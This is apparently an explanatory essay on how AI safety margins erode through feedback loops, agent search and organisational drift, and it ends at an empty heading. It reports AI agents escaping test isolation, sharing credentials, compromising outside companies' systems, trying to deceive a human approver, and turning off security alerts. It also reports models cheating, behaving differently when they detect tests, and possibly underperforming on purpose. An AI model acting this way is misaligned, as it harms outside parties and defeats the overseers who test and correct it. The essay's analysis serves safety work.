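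Retraining can converge on a bad result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which it converges on the settings with the highest performative risk when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Suppose a website promotes a topic at a level θ between 0 and 1. Promotion costs θ²/2 and earns θ times the public's interest, which is 0.75θ because promotion creates it. The site's net gain is 0.25θ², so it does best at full promotion. But if it starts there and keeps choosing the best level for the interest it last observed, the loop gain is 0.75. Promotion falls from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.56, and converges stably to zero, where the site earns nothing.

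Developers can sometimes stabilize the loop by including older data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. The simple loop suggests that this should help when the gain is negative, as when a forecast of heavy traffic empties a road and the next forecast, of an empty road, fills it again. At a gain of −1.5, the swings grow if each forecast uses only the last round, but they die out if it uses the average of the last two. Averaging cannot stabilize a loop with a gain of 1.1, because past and present deviations are in the same direction and do not cancel.

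### A ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to rely on the users' response. None of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy.

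During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

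OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the measures in its trials with users. If people reward agreement, a model that has learned to agree with them will do better in such a trial, so a wider margin on that measure could have meant that the problem was worse. OpenAI also wrote that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier.

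This is strong evidence that a model can pass its tests and then behave unacceptably in use, but it doesn't measure loop gain, because OpenAI did not report how much of the change came from user ratings. Other research supports the reverse link, from the model to its users. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic answers increased people's trust in, preference for and dependence on a model. Together, the two links could form an amplifying loop, in which agreeable answers win approval and approval trains the next model to be more agreeable. OpenAI's staff also formed a damping loop by noticing the problem within days and restoring the earlier version.

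### Experiments on AI bias and human bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people that came closer to measuring a feedback loop. In the first experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

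The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The same type of model had been 96% accurate when trained on the correct answers. They suspected that the bias grew because people's answers were inconsistent, which would make a small bias towards "sad" one of the few patterns a model could learn. To check, they trained one model on correct answers with a 3% bias and another on random answers with the same bias. The first reproduced the 3% bias, and the second answered "more sad" every time.

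Next, a new group judged faces on their own and then with the AI for 300 trials. In each trial they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Before working with the AI, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. The researchers tracked the first answer in each trial to find out whether participants had adopted the bias themselves. Other groups worked with human partners, or with partners that the researchers had mislabelled.

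| Partner | What participants believed | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Human | Human | No significant change over time (average 51.5%) | |

The bias in the AI's answers and people's belief that the answers came from an AI both contributed to the effect. When their partner disagreed with them, people working with the AI changed their answer 33% of the time, compared with 11% for people who knew they were working with another person.

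The bias was about 3 percentage points in the first group, 15 in the AI and 11 in the last block of the second group. One pass therefore multiplied it by almost four, which would be well above one if it were a loop gain, but the second group's answers were not used to train another AI, so the loop never closed. The bias also could not keep growing at that rate, because the share of "more sad" answers cannot exceed 100%. People who worked alone tended to lose their initial bias after the first block, which would dampen the growth somewhat.

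Feedback can also improve judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, with help from accurate, biased or noisy algorithms. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they made their estimates before seeing its answer. The biased one increased their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. By the researchers' measures, the two algorithms had equally large effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. A company therefore could not rely on asking its reviewers whether an AI agent had changed their judgement.

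The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and found that 85% of its pictures of a financial manager showed White men. People who saw these pictures became more likely to pick a White man from a set of faces as the probable financial manager, while those who saw abstract patterns did not. This experiment is closer to everyday use, but it again measures only the effect of AI on people.

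### Loops that researchers have proposed

Other feedback loops are still largely conjectural. Dohnány and colleagues propose that chatbots and vulnerable users can reinforce each other's false beliefs and contribute to psychiatric illness. *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* (Teixeira, Shergill and Laban, 2026) argues that habits people form with chatbots spread through their interactions with each other. Both describe a plausible path from a system's output back to its input, but neither provides a measure of the feedback's strength, or gain, that a safety case could use.

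The evidence for the coding company's loops is similarly incomplete. Yu and colleagues measured rising approval rates in real code review, but not whether faster approvals led managers to send reviewers more work. Establishing an amplifying loop would require evidence that managers did so and that the extra work further weakened review.

### Safety limits that create feedback

A rule designed to preserve a safety margin can become part of a feedback loop. Danielsson and Shin use "endogenous risk" for danger that a system generates or amplifies internally, rather than shocks from outside. It arises when people react to their surroundings and their actions also change them. They say that treating a market's risk as external is like playing roulette, where no bet affects the wheel. Trading is more like poker, because the outcome depends on what the other players do.

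Many banks set a limit on their value at risk, an estimate of how much they could lose on a single bad day. When the estimate exceeds the limit, the bank sells assets. This is prudent for one bank, but if many banks own similar assets and have similar limits, they all sell at once and prices fall further, which pushes more banks over their limits.

Suppose that whenever prices fall by 1%, each bank's rule makes it sell enough to lower them by another 0.02%. A single bank would see almost no effect from its own rule. With 10 such banks, the loop gain (the further fall as a fraction of the fall that triggered it) is 0.2, and an initial 1% fall grows to 1.25%. With 40 banks the gain is 0.8 and the same fall grows to 5%. With 50 banks the gain is 1, and nothing in the rule stops the decline. As on the Millennium Bridge, each participant adds a small amount, and the total depends on the number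 of participants.

Something like this happened in the stock market crash of October 1987. Investors with about $100 billion, roughly 3% of the market's value, were using portfolio insurance, a technique that limits losses by selling as prices fall. The market fell by about 10% from 14 to 16 October. According to Danielsson and Shin, the investors should have sold about $12 billion over those days under their formulas, but they had sold only about $4 billion. They still had about $8 billion to sell when the market opened on Monday 19 October, the day of the crash. An official commission concluded that these selling rules were an important cause of the crash's size and speed.

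Regulators have sometimes relaxed a safety rule because complying with it could worsen the danger it was meant to guard against. British life insurers normally had to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in the stock market. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the authorities suspended this test for several weeks, because insurers trying to pass it might have had to sell shares into a falling market and so push prices lower.

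*Risk Appetite and Endogenous Risk* (Zigrand, Shin and Danielsson, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. When traders operate under value-at-risk limits, feedback amplifies shocks, and assets start to move together even if the original shocks to them were independent. A bank that had spread its money across unrelated assets would then have less protection than it expected from its records.

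Limits on AI systems could interact in the same way. Suppose that many companies cap the number of changes per reviewer and send the surplus to the same outside firm. If a model update makes all their agents more productive at once, the firm's reviewers become overloaded and miss more faults. Each company's safety rule then requires a second review, which the same firm has to carry out. A company that tested its cap alone would have measured only its own small contribution to this feedback. Danielsson and Shin expect little feedback when each trader is small relative to the market or traders hold diverse positions. The companies could likewise reduce the feedback by using different outside reviewers, or by pausing their agents instead of passing on the surplus.

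## When an AI agent itself leaves its permitted conditions

An AI agent may leave its permitted conditions because doing so helps it finish its task, whereas the walkers on the Millennium Bridge made it sway by accident, and code reviewers who come to trust an agent weaken their checks without meaning to. The agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, and when the permitted steps fail, it may try others, including some that its operators assumed were out of reach. A margin sized for random variation may not keep an agent that searches in this way within its permitted conditions.

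### Random variation and search

If a fence has 10,000 boards and one is loose, a gust of wind that pushes on one board at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the loose one. A dog that tries each board in turn is certain to find it within 10,000 tries, and a dog that can see which board is loose needs only one. Making the other boards twice as thick would help the fence withstand a storm, but a dog could still get through at the loose board.

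An AI agent can use the result of one attempt to choose the next, whereas the load on an aircraft part varies randomly. A probability of failure calculated from random loads is therefore a poor guide to how soon an agent's search will find a weak point.

### Repeated attempts

Even random attempts will probably cross a boundary if there are enough of them. If each attempt independently has a probability p of crossing, the chance that at least one of n attempts does so is

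1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 1 in 10,000, this chance is 1% after 100 attempts, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. Suppose the coding company allows its agent to propose changes but not to merge them, and gives it 10,000 tasks in three months. If the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting round the restriction on each task, it will probably do so at least once. To keep the chance over the three months below 1 in 10,000, the company would need a chance per task below about 1 in 100 million, which is far lower than it could establish with any practical number of failure-free tests.

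Real attempts are not independent, and the kind of dependence matters. In the first four rows of the table, each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing unless an earlier crossing has changed that chance.

| 10,000 attempts | Chance of at least one crossing | Average number of crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 1 |
| 100 groups of 100, with the same result throughout each group | 1% | 1 |
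| Independent until the first crossing, after which operators close the gap | 63% | 0.63 |
| Independent until the first crossing, after which half of the attempts cross | 63% | about 1,840 |
| An agent tries 10,000 routes in turn, exactly one of which is open | 100% | 1 |

Attempts may share a result because they share a task and a test environment. Crossings are then rarer, but many happen at once. A developer that runs 100 scenarios 100 times each may therefore learn little more than it would from 100 runs. In the fourth row, which assumes that agents pass on what they find, an average of about 3,680 attempts remain after the first crossing, and half of them succeed.

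The chance of crossing can also depend on the task. Suppose it is 1 in 100 for tasks that the agent cannot complete by permitted means and zero for all others. If 1% of tasks cannot be completed by permitted means, the average chance is 1 in 10,000 per task, and the probability of at least one crossing in 10,000 tasks is again 63%. If managers are pleased with the agent and give it harder work, which raises the share of such tasks to 5%, that probability becomes 99%.

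### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on a test environment that it believed was isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got around this isolation on 8 July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July, while looking for solutions to their test tasks, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also compromised some of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

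The agents were working on separate tasks, but they left messages for one another on a shared internal service and passed on credentials and tools. One agent's discovery could therefore help many others, as in the fourth row of the table. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had compromised the shared service. It spent two days fixing the service and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day.

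Hard tasks played a large part in the exchange. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the exchange when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

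OpenAI found that probing outside the permitted environment became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model involved. The probing sometimes earned a reward, which can reinforce the behaviour and create a feedback loop. Measurements taken early in training may therefore underestimate how often the finished model leaves its permitted environment.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model that was responsible for most of the activity as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. A safety margin based on computing power might therefore have missed the difference between the models.

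Outside researchers have checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research published an analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The evidence about training and the earlier warning signs therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on some of those signs.

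### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The test environment had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the environment. Anthropic had assumed that there was no access, and had told the models so.

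In the most serious incident, a model extracted credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's production data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents occurred in April. When Anthropic contacted two of the organisations in late July, neither had noticed.

For much of the time, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise, and they had not broken out of anything. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. But the three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on, Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that three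 isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

The incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500, but four came from the same scenario. The chance of at least one more crossing in the next 10,000 runs would be 35% if all six were independent, or 19% if the four related runs count as one event. Neither figure would apply once Anthropic had closed the connection.

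### The UK institute's 122 runs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It did not expect the agents to use the connection to target real people. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

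Mythos 5 took seventeen of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Five other models took none in the remaining 44 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they were not separate incidents. That agent also left instructions that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant. In some runs, an error in the instructions had made the task look impossible by permitted means. That error cannot be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

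AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The open connection was known, recorded and unchanged, so a safety case based only on checks of the test environment would have revealed no problem.

### From tests to ordinary use

Agents took unsanctioned actions in 8% of AISI's runs, about 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's review. The gap is unsurprising because AISI ran one demanding evaluation with open internet access, while Anthropic reviewed a much larger body of tests. The incidents are strong evidence that boundaries can fail when a capable agent has a reason to cross them, but they don't give a failure rate for ordinary deployment, where tasks and safeguards differ.

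The safeguards seem to matter a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its products could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. Both companies judged their own safeguards against behaviour they already knew about, so the safeguards might work less well against new kinds of behaviour.

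The benefit of even a 100-fold improvement depends on the number of attempts. If the chance of a crossing fell from 1 in 10,000 per attempt to 1 in a million, the probability of at least one crossing in 10,000 independent attempts would fall from 63% to 1%. Over a million attempts, however, it would be 63% again, and a widely used agent could make a million attempts quickly.

Some evidence also comes from everyday work. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after incidents during its use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes another internal case, in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and turned off security alerts. These cases show that agents can leave permitted conditions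 outside tests, but a rate can't be calculated from them either without knowing how many tasks were involved.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

A developer could try to estimate the rate by making its tests resemble ordinary work, with all the usual safeguards on. But a model may still detect that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. If it then behaves differently, the test is a separate operating regime, and good results there are weak evidence of how the model behaves in use.

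Suppose that a model recognises a fraction s of tests. It misbehaves at rate a when it recognises a test and at rate b otherwise, and it never mistakes real use for a test. The developer then measures a rate of

sa + (1 − s)b

If an agent leaves its permitted conditions in 0.1% of the tests it recognises as tests (a) and 2% of the time otherwise, including in real use (b), and it recognises 90% of tests (s), the measured rate is 0.29%, about a seventh of the rate in real use. If the next model recognises 99% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 0.12%. The developer would see an apparent improvement in safety although behaviour in real use had not changed. Running more of the same tests would make the measured rate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in real use.

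In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported an early measurement of this problem. They had trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and evaluated them on 26 tests. Covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, with the rate rising from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The researchers thought that awareness of being tested probably explained part of the improvement. o3 mentioned being tested too rarely for those cases to explain most of its fall in covert actions, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

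Developers now also look for signs that a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document describing the model and its safety tests, Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released later that year, Anthropic reported signs that awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can use the 43% to correct the test results.

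A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of a larger set of such traps, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws. peralice calls the work very tentative.

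Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. According to Infobae, the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points on a test of whether agents respected warnings. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

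A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than knowing that it was a test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen then told models only that they were being tested, it made no significant difference, but stating the right or wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The tests only approximately matched the real cases, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

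Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more extreme example from Anthropic. Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still refused ordinary harmful requests, but it could be led to comply if the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A developer who tested it only with ordinary requests would have missed the problem.

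Evaluation awareness also weakens inability arguments. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned models could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. If they did, a low score would not show that a model lacks the capability. Anthropic also acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

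More realistic tests can help, but according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, even if it uses real conversations. OpenAI has had some success with tests based on failures it saw in use, and found that improving a model's results on them also made it behave more safely once deployed. But this method can only start from failures that have already happened.

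## How organisations use up their safety margins

An agent that always obeys its permissions can still end up outside the tested regime, because the people who set those permissions can widen them, give the agent more work, or check it less. Each change may look reasonable to the person who makes it, especially if nothing has gone wrong. Safety researchers described this kind of drift in ferries and chemical plants long before AI agents existed, and recent measurements show something similar in how people supervise coding agents.

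### Rasmussen's model

The best-known account is Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), which draws on decades of research into industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Rasmussen pictured an organisation's working practice as a point that moves inside three boundaries. The organisation fails economically if the point crosses the first boundary, its staff have more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third.

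Rules never settle every detail of a job, so people try small variations in how they do it. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push for lower costs, which moves practice away from the economic boundary, and staff look for easier ways to work, which moves it away from the workload boundary. Together, these steady pressures tend to move practice towards the boundary of safe operation. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while they continue.

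One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. People in different parts of the business had made separate decisions about the ship's equipment, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable, each trying to save money or time. None of them could see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen thought that if an extra safety measure had prevented the final mistake in such an accident, another mistake would very likely have caused the accident later.

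Rasmussen saw the same pattern in court reports on other disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Because these cases were chosen for ending in disaster, they cannot show how often organisations drift or how many resist. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, which shows that these pressures could cause it but not that they usually do.

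### Why the loss stays hidden

Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't cause an accident. Rasmussen pointed out that breaching one layer therefore has "no immediate, visible effect", and that the layers tend to decay when cost pressure dominates.

Suppose the coding company has three independent checks on its agent's work, and each misses one in 10 harmful changes. The agent makes 10 harmful changes a quarter, and an incident occurs when one gets past every check.

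| Checks still working | Harmful changes that get through | Chance of a quarter without an incident | Chance of a year without an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 99% | 96% |
| 2 | 1% | 90% | 67% |
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 1.5% |

Losing one check makes harmful changes ten times as likely to get through, yet the company would still have a two-in-three chance of a year without an incident. If a manager initially thought it equally likely that two or three checks were working, a clean year would justify raising the probability that three were working from 50% to only 59%.

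The company's managers can then use up the margin because they know it is there. They know that reviewers handle 20 changes a day and that the estimated limit is 60, so they see room for more. If they raise the workload by 10% after each quarter without an incident, the sixth increase takes reviewers past 35 changes a day, where they might start to skim, and the twelfth takes them past 60. The other checks hide the shrinking margin, and the lack of incidents encourages managers to raise the workload again.

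### The normalisation of deviance

Rasmussen's account explains how an organisation can lose a margin without noticing. Organisations also receive visible warnings and come to accept them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her history of the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle.

Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the common view that managers had knowingly broken them to keep to their schedule. They treated the first O-ring damage as a departure from the design, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The next review started from that conclusion, so later damage looked like more of something they had already accepted, and each safe return seemed to support the earlier decision. This process produced the "factor of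 three" that Feynman criticised.

Normalisation is much harder to recognise before a disaster than after one. Engineers often investigate an anomaly and correctly find it harmless, and no organisation could operate if it stopped for every surprise. It helps to ask whether people accepted the anomaly because they had learned what caused it or only because nothing bad had followed. The coding company might have good reason to stop worrying about a type of error after finding that a later test always catches it, but ten weeks without an incident would be a much weaker reason.

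### Whether people always use up added safety

Rasmussen expected that if designers widened a margin, people would adapt to compensate. He gave radar on ships and anti-lock brakes on cars as examples. In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes took more risks than those without them and had about as many accidents.

Seat belts are a counterexample. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied American seat-belt laws and found that greater belt use reduced deaths. If belted drivers had become more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of an increase in those deaths.

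If designers widen a margin by an amount a and people use up a fraction c of the increase, the margin grows by (1 − c)a. The Munich trial suggests that c is near one, while the seat-belt study suggests that it is near zero. For example, if better tools raised the coding company's review limit from 60 changes a day to 80, and managers responded by raising the workload from 20 to 30, the margin would grow from 40 to 50. The managers would have used up 10 of the 20 extra changes, so c would be 0.5.

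One plausible reason for the difference is that drivers feel better brakes every day but notice no effect from a seat belt until they crash. By this reasoning, spare reviewing capacity is especially likely to disappear, because managers can see it and profit from using it. Hiding the margin would be a poor solution, since people could then cross the boundary without knowing it. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it. He argued that working close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a large margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure.

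### A systems analysis of coding agents

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied similar ideas to AI developers that use coding agents internally. They published the analysis in June 2026. Without access to a real company's operations, they modelled a generic developer from public documents, such as safety policies and risk reports, and gave it safeguards like those that leading companies describe. They then used three established methods:

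- System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) treats published policies as a design and looks for missing parts, such as a safety duty that nobody has been assigned.
- System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps who controls what and asks how each control could fail to keep the system safe. For instance, staff might correctly decide to shut down an agent, but too late because an alert was waiting in a queue.
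- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) asks how ordinary variations in several jobs could combine to cause harm even if every part works as designed.

FRAM produced the scenarios closest to Rasmussen's drift. In one, staff grant more and more exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and keep the same review requirements as the number of changes grows. The same pressures for speed and fewer alerts act on every safeguard, so the safeguards weaken together. In the earlier example with three checks, if each check's miss rate rose from 10% to 20%, the share of harmful changes that got through would rise eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%.

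A monitoring rule meant to catch a rare disaster should almost never catch anything, so its silence is a poor reason to remove it.

In a second scenario, the change is sudden because the company replaces its model but leaves the monitors calibrated to the old one. In a third scenario, the agent's code, tests and documentation accumulate. The agent uses them as a guide for its next task, and reviewers use them to judge what is normal. If the agent has a consistent blind spot, the tests it writes can have the same blind spot and fail to reveal it. The company could then measure a stable error rate even though the standard it measures against keeps changing.

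Carlucci and colleagues derived all three scenarios by analysis and say they have not confirmed that any of them occurs in practice. FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, but the researchers had only descriptions of how it should be done. They also used language models to suggest patterns, and dropped two that turned out to be unrealistic or ordinary software problems.

The STECA findings are observations about documents only. For example, the published policies don't specify who has the authority to pause or restrict a model, but a company may have assigned that authority without disclosing it.

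Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports some monitoring details that come from the companies themselves. OpenAI says that an AI monitor reviews about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and returns results about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries of agents' activity a week. If they kept reading thirty a week while the number of sessions doubled, the share they checked would halve, even if no one relaxed a rule.

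### How users widen an agent's permissions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, a coding agent that at the time asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving every step to intervening when needed, which does not necessarily mean giving up oversight. This is plausible, though only some interruptions are safety checks. In 17% of cases, users stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Heavy users may also have been more trusting from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of experience.

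Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a closer example of accumulating exceptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

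Users approved 97% of the requests they did see. Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test users' attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

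This fits a hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that people review requests less closely the more of them they see in a session. However, testers who click through quickly also see more requests, which could explain part of the decline. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic made it the default in place of individual approvals. The company was defending its own product, but the experiment suggests that replacing a safeguard that has weakened can restore some of the margin. Users also used part of the gain to do more work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions, and according to the earlier article, business customers who adopted the automated check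 completed about 25% more code changes.

Judging by the experiment's figures, this increase uses up only a small part of the added safety. The testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check let through 11%. Even if the number of dangerous commands also rose by 25%, the check would let through only about a sixth as many as the testers did. The comparison assumes that longer, less supervised sessions don't lead to new kinds of harm.

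### How review thins out as code increases

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest record of pressure on reviewers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of using AI to double completed code changes per engineer within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

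The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The way the company reviewed code changed substantially:

| Share of proposed changes with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

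Both of Rasmussen's pressures appear here. Management set a target for output, and reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. The company measured success by the number of completed changes, which did not reflect the loss of review.

But the study did not find a loss of safety. The share of changes that undid earlier ones, a rough sign of mistakes, fell slightly. Changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes. Automated review may have replaced the checks people stopped doing, or the remaining defects may have been too rare or too slow to show up in these measures. He and colleagues interpret the data as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out hidden problems.

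Public software projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source AI code from 224 organisations. Excluding accounts that submitted changes in bulk, human comments per thousand lines had fallen by mid-2026 to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, the same share as before. A safety case that required only that someone review each change would not have revealed the decline in comments.

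A fixed amount of human attention spread over more code could explain much of the decline, even if reviewers became no less careful. Regular contributors' output of code rose by a median of 183%, to 2.83 times its earlier level. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. This comparison is rough because the output figure covers a narrower group of contributors. Yu and colleagues' study of reviewers also found signs of longer queues. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours in each reviewer's earlier period to 13.5 hours in the later one, even though reviewers wrote fewer comments.

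### How aviation restores its margins

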